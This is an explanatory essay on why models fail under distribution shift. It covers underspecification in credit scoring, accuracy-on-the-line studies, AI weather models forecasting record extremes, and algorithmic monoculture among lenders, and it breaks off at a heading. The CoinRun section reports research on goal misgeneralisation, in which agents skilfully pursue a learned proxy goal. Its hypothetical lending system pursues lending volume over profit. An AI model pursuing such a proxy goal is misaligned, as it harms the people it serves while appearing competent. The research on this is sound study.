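Watching the first payments on trial loans helps only once conditions have begun to change. A lender usually has to decide whether to use a model before then, when all its records come from ordinary times. It can test the model on some of those records, but a model that will fail in a recession may score as well on them as one that will not.

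Suppose that in the hypothetical lender's records, every self-employed borrower applied through a broker and every salaried borrower applied directly. One model predicts default from employment type and another from application channel. Both predict 10% for the same 2,000 people and 2% for the same 8,000, so they have the same AUC (0.68) and calibration on any held-out sample. Then the lender improves its website, and half of each group now applies through a broker. The employment model's predictions are still accurate for both groups. The channel model still predicts 10% for broker applicants and 2% for direct applicants, but both now default at a rate of 3.6%, so its AUC falls to 0.5.

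This is underspecification. The application channel is a shortcut feature, which predicts the outcome in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A few exceptions in the records barely help. If 20 of the 2,000 self-employed borrowers had applied directly, a random fifth of the records would include about four of them, with a two-in-three chance that none of the four had defaulted.

### Networks that differed only in their random seed

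Training a neural network starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also took a larger network already trained on 300 million other images and made 30 versions of it, which differed only in the random choices made during their final training on ImageNet.

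They then ran "stress tests", meaning trials on altered or unusual inputs. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | Standard network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
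| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2 points) | 52.0% (0.5 points) |

If the results follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 standard networks would beat the worst by about half a point on ordinary images and 11 points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not clearly predict which networks would do well on pixelated ones.

The copies' accuracy varied much less on images of objects in unusual settings, a more natural kind of shift. But two copies with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes. Pairs of standard networks gave different answers for 16% of ordinary images and 51% of images with unusual settings.

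Another of their cases is a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

The early data show this rate but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.7 with D = 2 gives a rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.25 with D = 20. At the epidemic's peak, less than 5% of the population is infected in the first case and 48% in the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, two fits to the same early data predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fitted value depended on the value from which training started.

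Calibration can vary in the same way. Researchers trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Two versions they compared had nearly identical calibration for the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration for a fifth.

### When the ordinary test favours the shortcut

In these cases, the ordinary test cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one, and sometimes the bad one scores higher. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink reflected what the doctors knew from examining the patient, so a model that ignored it would have scored lower on similar photographs. But the ink would be missing if the model were used before a doctor had made that judgement. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical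 AI Applications* (2025) describes a similar case, a model for detecting collapsed lungs that learned to look for the chest tube doctors insert after diagnosis.

Models may use a shortcut even when the genuine feature would be enough. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied simple classifiers on easy tasks and found two reasons. The geometric reason is that when a shortcut works for most examples, only a few exceptions are left to fit, which can make the overall solution simpler. The statistical reason is that a feature that usually agrees with the label gains influence early in training and loses it only slowly.

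### CoinRun

The same ambiguity can affect what a system tries to achieve. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Only the coin earned a reward. The layouts of the 100,000 training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

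When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which in training had always earned the same reward as going to the coin. Testing it on more levels like the training ones could not have shown which of the two goals it had learned.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. But a little variety is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region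 was quite large.

An average score can make this kind of failure look like partial success. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a loss of skill, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Under their definition, the agent earns little reward in the new conditions, and its behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of some goal than by a fixed set of reactions. They tried the definition on paths they had constructed in a small grid. They calculated a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, compared with 7% for an agent that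 had memorised a route and wandered when it started elsewhere. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The distinction matters because an agent that has lost its skill can cause only accidents, while one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal may do more damage the more capable it is. Suppose the hypothetical lender uses an automated system to find customers and rewards it for profit. In good years, the lenient policy earns $3 for every $100 lent, so more lending brings more profit, and the system may learn to pursue lending instead of profit. In a bad year, the policy loses $10 for every $100 lent. A system that had stopped working would find few customers and lose little, but one skilful enough to raise lending from $100 million to $150 million would raise the loss from $10 million to $15 million.

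### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift

These failures seem to conflict with the accuracy line, the finding that image models that are more accurate on ordinary photographs are usually more accurate on shifted ones too. If that held generally, a lender could choose the model that scores best in ordinary conditions and expect it to be the best in a recession.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 models to test how widely accuracy in ordinary conditions predicts accuracy in changed ones. They plotted accuracy on a scale that stretches the extremes, so that going from 84% to 98% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. On this scale, ordinary accuracy explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy on several recreated test sets. It explained 98% for satellite images, where models trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 were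 tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018. The type of model, its settings and the amount of training data had little effect on the relationship.

The pattern did not hold for breast-tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on ordinary images scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new hospital. The relationship was also weak when the researchers added random noise to small photographs, where ordinary accuracy explained only 44% of the variation. That share rose to 93% when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs.

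They offer a theory that fits these results. Imagine each class of images as a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and a shift as a movement of the clouds. If the movement is in a random direction, it will almost certainly be nearly unrelated to the particular features any one model relies on. It then affects all models in much the same way, and their order is preserved. The departure from a straight line is at most proportional to

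1 ÷ √(number of dimensions)

The line can fail if the shift is concentrated in features that some models use and others do not, or if it changes the shape of the clouds. Both are plausible in lending. A credit model has far fewer inputs than an image has pixels, and a recession changes employment, incomes and house prices together rather than at random. Candidate models may differ most in how they use these features.

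The line also comes from comparing models of very different quality. A lender normally chooses between a few good candidates with almost the same score, which is closer to D'Amour and colleagues' comparison of identical networks. The line helps little with that choice, even where it fits well overall.

### Do the benchmarks favour the line?

Several more recent studies have asked whether researchers' choice of tests makes the line look stronger than it is. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can make the relation negative. A model that uses irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels can score higher on ordinary data and lower after a shift.

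*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) studied a shortcut in driving images, where the colour of a truck or bus is a clue to the type of vehicle. When the researchers raised the strength of this link in the training images from 0.75 to 0.9, the score for trucks rose by 4.2% on a test with the same link and fell by 21% on a test without it.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and proved that the line disappears under those conditions. One condition, which Salaudeen gave earlier in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the shortcut's link with the outcome reverses or becomes much weaker. Most of the leading benchmarks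 the team examined still showed the line. The team concluded that these benchmarks do not contain harmful changes in shortcuts, so a good result on them is not evidence that a model avoids shortcuts.

This argument could become circular, since a researcher who keeps only the tests where the line fails will always find that it fails. Users need to know how often real changes in conditions are of the harmful kind. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural upheavals such as a pandemic, which researchers did not design to favour either answer. Other work supports the complaint that standard tests are too gentle. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the supposedly different domains within common benchmarks closely resemble each other, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

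The correlation between accuracy in ordinary conditions and accuracy in new ones can also hold across a whole test set while reversing on much of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to recognise whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation was 0.86. The researchers then searched for a large set of images with a negative correlation, and found a set of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total, where it was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, among others.

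A search through so many images might find such a set by chance, so the researchers chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The result also held when the two groups had entirely different designs. Random sets of images kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected images were not simply the hardest.

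The size of the problem varied greatly between datasets. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of the test data for online comments, but only 6% for sketches of objects. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That is possible, but a correlation of −0.3 is weak and shows only that models with better average performance tended to do somewhat worse on that data.

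The reversal did not appear in vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. The researchers used these models without further training, and the models' correlations on the selected images ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been equally unfamiliar to the models, or equally familiar if the public datasets were in their training data. The best vision-language model tested in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) scored only 37.9% on questions meant to expose reliance on shortcuts.

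The most relevant evidence for lenders probably comes from WhyShift's tabular datasets. When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, models' accuracy on the original data often correlated only weakly with their accuracy on the new data.

### Choosing tests before a model goes into use

A useful test must include a condition under which good and bad models behave differently. A lender that holds out a period of its records for testing should therefore choose that period by its economic conditions. If the records include one recession, the lender can train candidate models on the other years and test them on the recession. It will then want to retrain the chosen model with the recession included, but no recession will be left to test the final version. If the records include two recessions, the lender can train on each and test on the other.

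Held-out regions are easier to find. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their performance varied widely on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so testing on more British participants would hardly have helped to choose a score that worked for the others. The lender could likewise hold out towns where a large employer had closed, even if the national economy did well throughout the period its records cover.

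Passing one such test is limited evidence that a system will pass another. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks, those that coped best with one kind of image damage were not clearly better at coping with the other kinds, although a sample of 50 could be too small to reveal a weak relationship.

The lender can also separate features deliberately. To choose between the employment model and the channel model, it could invite 100 self-employed people to apply directly, then lend to them. The employment model predicts ten defaults and the channel model predicts two. These 100 loans would be far more informative than a random held-out sample of 2,000, but the lender would have to wait for the outcomes and bear the losses.

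The lender can also run a version of this test without making new loans. It takes a self-employed applicant's record, changes only the application channel, and runs both models again. The employment model still predicts 10%, while the channel model's prediction drops to 2%. This shows what each model relies on, but the lender still has to judge whether the channel should affect the prediction.

Either version works only for features that somebody thought to separate. Li (2023), in *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, points out that most research assumes a dataset contains a single shortcut, when there may be several. A model that passes the test for application channel may still rely on the applicant's postcode.

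Developers can compare equally good models without identifying the shortcut in advance or having outcomes from the new conditions. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek, Jiang and colleagues found that when models' accuracy in new conditions has a linear relationship with their ordinary accuracy, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows almost the same line. A developer can therefore measure agreement on unlabelled data from the new conditions and use it to estimate accuracy there. If agreement does not follow a line, accuracy probably does not either, and the ordinary score may be an unreliable guide to performance in the new conditions.

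The lender could use the same idea without waiting for a recession, by giving its models invented applicants at 10% unemployment. Its decision tree, straight line and logistic regression agree closely within the range of its records, but for these applicants they predict default rates from 3.7% to 6.9%. This disagreement shows that the records are not enough to determine the default rate at 10% unemployment.

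Agreement between models is less informative, because they can share a mistake. Ten decision trees trained on the lender's records with different seeds would all predict about 3.7%. Langosco and colleagues' agents also behaved consistently across seeds, so comparing several of them would not have revealed the problem. The lender should therefore compare models that differ in form and inputs as well as in seed.

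## Can models trained on past weather forecast record-breaking weather?

Weather forecasters routinely compare models that solve equations for how the atmosphere moves with models that learn from past weather. They also have a cleaner test than lenders have, because air obeys the same physical laws in a record heatwave as on a mild day. The link between today's weather and tomorrow's therefore stays fixed even when the inputs move outside the training data. A record is also easy to define, as a value beyond anything in the training period for that place and time of year. One year of global data contains hundreds of thousands of records, counting each place and time separately.

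A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and calculates how it will change, in small time steps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading one in two ways: as a single detailed forecast, called HRES, and as an ensemble of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting points. If ten of the 50 forecasts pass 40°C, the estimated chance of that happening is 20%.

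An AI weather model is a neural network that takes in the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. It learns mainly from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Most developers use data from 1979 onwards from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. Most AI models still need a physics-based system to estimate their starting conditions.

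### Training without the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the AI weather model FourCastNet with and without data on the strongest tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at the centre, so to exclude them the researchers deleted every moment from 1979 to 2015 when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed storms of roughly category 3 to 5, and a quarter of the training data.

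The researchers prepared five versions of the data and trained five copies of the model on each. They then tested the models on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly equivalent to category 5.

| Training data | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
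| Strong cyclones removed everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from the Western Pacific only | Storms there strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from the North Atlantic only | Same pattern for storms there |

The models trained without strong cyclones gave no warning that their forecasts were wrong. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts showed the storm weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days. In almost all the forecasts from models trained on all the data, the pressure fell below 970 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the models predicted that it would weaken towards the range of intensities they were trained on. The hypothetical lender's decision tree has a similar weakness at high unemployment.

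Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the models trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones about as well as the others.

Their training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to different physics. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released when water vapour condenses, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from temperature contrasts, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two types. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped, but only partly. Models trained without strong Western Pacific storms matched those trained on all the data for only 3 of 13 storms there, perhaps because they had far fewer strong storms to learn from.

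The researchers also checked whether the failed forecasts broke physical laws more than the successful ones. In a real cyclone, the inward push of air pressure roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating wind. Neither the models trained on all the data nor those trained without strong cyclones reproduced this balance within about 200 km of the centre. Forcing a model to reproduce it might therefore not make up for a lack of strong cyclones in the training data.

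The experiment covered one type of storm and one fairly early AI model, which Sun and colleagues chose partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect newer models to share the weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they did not test this. They suggest adding simulated rare events to the training data.

### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

On 16 April 2024, one place in the United Arab Emirates received 259.5 mm of rain in 24 hours, reportedly a national record. Dubai Airport received 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier.

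The storm's rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in the AI models' training data. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that Google DeepMind's GraphCast still forecast it eight days ahead, while another AI model, FuXi, underestimated it. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, also forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, according to a review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026).

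Sun and colleagues explain the success as "translocation", meaning that the model applied what it had learned from similar storms in other regions to Dubai, where such rain was new. They found no evidence of extrapolation, which would mean forecasting something stronger than any comparable event in the model's global training data.

### Physics-based forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind speed at a point on land went beyond its 1979–2017 extreme for that calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. One heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points, so these records are not independent events.

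The researchers compared HRES with the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Across all weather, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks), and all three beat it on wind at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for short-range forecasts and narrowed beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

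The AI models predicted too few record-breaking events and underestimated their intensity. The models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in the training data. The models also tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they shared training data.

Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology [KIT], 2026). The study covered only deterministic AI models, which give a single forecast without probabilities. Physics World reported that the team was now testing probabilistic models.

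### How selecting record days can bias a comparison

Zhang and colleagues' main measure of error used only cases in which a record had occurred. This can reward a forecaster for predicting extremes too often, a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. An invented example shows how it happens:

1. On 100 mornings, the available information is the same. The afternoon temperature then reaches 35°C on 5 days, 37°C on 20, 39°C on 50, 41°C on 20 and 43°C on 5. The old record is 40°C.
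2. Nobody can tell these days apart in advance, so the forecast with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 39°C, every day. Deterministic AI models tend to predict this kind of average because their training usually minimises squared error.
3. An evaluator looks only at the 25 days that broke the record. Their average temperature was 41.4°C, so the forecasts appear to be 2.4 degrees too low.
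4. The evaluator then looks only at the five days that broke the record by at least 2 degrees. The forecasts now appear to be 4 degrees too low.

The forecasts seem to have a cap, but no forecaster with the same information could have had a lower average squared error over the 100 days. The table compares this forecaster's root mean squared error with that of two others.

| Forecast | Error, all 100 days | Error, 25 record days |
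|---|---|---|
| Always 39°C | 1.8°C | 2.5°C |
| Always 41°C | 2.7°C | 0.9°C |
| A random draw from the 100 outcomes | 2.5°C | 3.1°C |

Always predicting 41°C is the worst choice overall but the best on record days, because the evaluator has thrown away its 75 false alarms.

A single physics-based run is more like the random draw, since it shows one possible outcome instead of the average. In this example, the random draw does worse than the mean even on record days. The selection effect can therefore explain why the AI models seem to have a cap, but it does not fully explain why HRES beat them. HRES might predict extremes too often, it might contain better information, or the data used to check the forecasts might favour it.

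Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran other tests. HRES also did better when they counted false alarms, and when they selected cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred.

### Missed records and false alarms

Zhang later worked with other statisticians on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies how the choice of metric affects such comparisons. It compares forecasts for 2022 from HRES and three deterministic AI models, including Microsoft's Aurora, and checks them all against the same data. The table converts the models' error rates into numbers per 100 records that occurred. The first figure in each pair is the number of records the model correctly predicted, and the second is the number of false alarms.

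| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 / 99 | 51 / 43 | 38 / 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 / 30 | 30 / 18 | 9 / 19 |
| Aurora | 27 / 11 | 35 / 10 | 10 / 6 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 / 18 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 14 |

For every 100 heat records, HRES caught 26 more than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms. HRES's raw forecasts are therefore a better choice than Aurora's only if missing a heat record does more harm than about 3.3 false alarms. For wind records, the threshold is about two false alarms.

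HRES generally had the smallest errors when the researchers looked only at records that had occurred. With a score that also counted false alarms, all the AI models did better than HRES at longer lead times. That score has its own bias, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

They found that all four models contained similar amounts of information about extremes, although Pangu-Weather had somewhat less. Most of the difference in scores came from calibration, which was also where the LendingClub models failed. Forecasters can still use an AI forecast that is consistently too mild if they issue warnings before the predicted value reaches the record.

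An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026), tried to measure this information directly. The researchers converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities, using the outcomes that had followed similar forecasts, and then scored only the part of each probability forecast that concerned extremes. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds. But the researchers used the same outcomes for the conversion and the scoring, so the results show how useful the forecasts could be, rather than how well they would have worked at the time.

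### AI models that forecast probabilities

Newer AI models produce ensembles, which allows a more direct comparison with ECMWF's ensemble. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if a record occurs and 0.09 if it does not. Because the average includes days without records, it penalises false alarms as well as missed records.

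Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two Google DeepMind models on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

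A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, which means that much of its weakness was a correctable bias. The correction also improved its Brier score by 14%, less than the AI models' advantage, but made the ensemble predict records too often.

A second study, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), included cold and wind as well as heat. It tested four AI ensembles using a score that covers both the probability and the severity of a record. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. Three were 16–19% better for wind, but the fourth, a small version of DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse. The advantages generally shrank at longer lead times, to 2–10% for heat at ten days.

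For heat two days ahead, the AI models' advantage grew to 55–62% when the researchers raised the threshold to two local standard deviations above the old record. A hard cap would be expected to shrink the advantage, but only 28 cases passed that threshold. Part of the advantage came from the physics-based ensemble, which predicted such extreme heat about eight times too often.

About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on the heat-record score two days ahead came from cases in which no record occurred. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is a different skill from anticipating records. When records did occur, the model's full temperature forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

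### Disagreement about which records occurred

The two studies used different data to determine what weather had occurred. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, while Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate from which HRES starts its forecasts. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis. Only 317,268 appeared in both, less than a third of the distinct records across the two datasets.

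The data used to score forecasts can change which model ranks first. When Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts against ERA5 instead of the operational analysis, their AI models scored much closer to the physics-based ensemble, and did worse than it on the Brier score for records three days ahead. By contrast, a model trained only on ERA5 beat the ensemble when scored against ERA5 but not against the operational analysis.

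Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of checking the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, checking all the models against the same data. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when all were checked against the operational analysis. For wind records that had occurred, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either dataset. The evidence for a weakness in the deterministic AI models is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

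Station measurements provide a more direct check, although both datasets already include them. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had 7–10% better Brier scores for record heat than the physics-based ensemble three days ahead, and 16–19% better scores half a day later. But 50–52% of the heat records at these stations were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

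### Cyclone tracks and cyclone strength

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, models trained without strong cyclones predicted storm tracks about as well as models trained on the full dataset, but failed badly at predicting storm strength. A cyclone's track depends largely on large-scale winds, which are not usually rare even when the storm is.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic AI models on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. To evaluate the track forecasts, they measured how much probability each ensemble gave to the places where the storm went. They left out storms that too few of the forecasts reproduced.

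| Period | Storms compared | AI model | Share of storms on which it beat the physics-based ensemble on location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 106 | GenCast | 68% |
| 2021–2023 | 106 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% |
| 2025 | 41 | GenCast, operational version | 78% |
| 2025 | 41 | FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2 | About 90% |

The 2025 models were much less successful at predicting strength. FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis. Both AI models had extra training on operational data, in which cyclone winds are stronger than in ERA5, but their storms stayed about as strong as ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the original training data may still have influenced them.

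The AI models did learn that storms with lower pressure have stronger winds. The rank correlation between pressure and wind was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis. Their storms therefore had a fairly realistic structure despite being too weak.

All 178 storms were known to have formed, and the forecasts began shortly before the first recorded winds, so the test does not show how often the models predict cyclones that never form. Chalumeau and colleagues also mention TCBench, another benchmark in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone tracks better than the AI ensembles.

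Unusual typhoon tracks can be harder for AI models to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### What carries over to lending

The 2026 studies suggest that AI models do not generally fail once the weather passes a local record. For heat, the best probabilistic models often beat the physics-based ensemble. The evidence for wind is mixed, and cyclones in AI forecasts are often too weak.

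But the replies to Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the cyclone experiment with newer models. A temperature that breaks a record in Paris may be common in Madrid, so a global model may have learned from similar weather elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and that it is still unknown whether AI models can forecast cyclones or rainfall more extreme than any on record.

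The selection problem also applies to lending. If a lender compares two models only on borrowers who defaulted, the one that predicts higher risks for everyone will look better. The study of the Chinese fintech lender has this weakness where it compares predicted risks among defaulters before and after the credit squeeze. Its AUC results avoid the problem because they also include borrowers who repaid.

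Success in forecasting the weather is much weaker evidence of how well models will predict what happens in a recession. The same physical laws govern cyclones in the Pacific and the Atlantic, so a model can use what it learns from one ocean to forecast in the other. In a recession, a relationship shift can make records from another country or an earlier decade misleading. A lender's predictions can also affect how many people default, whereas a forecast does not change the path of a storm.

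Forecasters can also combine the two kinds of model, which a lender can't do because it has no physics-based model. During floods in North China in July 2023, an AI model supplied the large-scale weather to a regional physics-based model. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports that this extended useful forecasts of the heaviest rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5.

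## Do systems trained on the same data fail together?

The three AI weather models in Zhang and colleagues' study tended to make errors on the same events, so a forecaster who consults all three gets fewer than three independent forecasts. The equivalent in lending is a monoculture, where many organisations use the same or very similar models or data.

More variety within each system's training data can mean less variety across systems. If ten lenders pool their records, each can train on more kinds of borrower and more local downturns, but any condition missing from the pool is missing for all ten.

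Suppose each of ten lenders has a 5% chance of using a badly wrong model. The expected number of failures is 10 × 5% = 0.5 whether or not the failures are linked, but the chance of many failures at once depends heavily on how strongly they are linked. In the middle row of the table, there is a 2.5% chance that a flaw in shared data ruins every model, and separate risks raise each lender's total chance of failure to 5%.

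| Link between the lenders | None fail | One fails | Two to four fail | Five or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 59.9% | 31.5% | 8.6% | 0.006% |
| Half of the risk shared | 75.2% | 19.8% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| One shared model | 95% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

A supervisor who examined each lender separately would find the same 5% risk in all three cases. But borrowers can usually go to another lender when one fails, and may have nowhere to go when most fail together.

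Pooling could still be worthwhile. If it cut each lender's risk of failure from 5% to 2%, the expected number of failures among the ten lenders would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, but the chance of all ten failing together would rise from almost zero to 2%.

### When a more accurate algorithm makes both lenders worse off

A monoculture can do harm even if conditions never change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff, whose judgement is independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

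The same model applies to two lenders that can each fund one of three businesses, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whoever funds them. Suppose the lenders' staff pick the best business 57% of the time and the algorithm picks it 60% of the time. The table shows the average value a lender gets. The calculation uses one of the paper's ranking models, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of businesses it puts in the wrong order.

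| Lender's own method | Competitor uses its staff | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A lender gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. But when both choose it, each gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 each would get if both relied on their staff.

The loss comes from the lender that chooses second. If both lenders use the same ranking, the second has to take the algorithm's second choice. Its own staff would give it an independent opinion, and if their favourite business is still available, that favourite is better on average than a second choice.

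The effect is small here, as it is in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. In one, the firms do about 4% worse with the shared algorithm. The effect disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and under another a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

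### The hedge funds of August 2007

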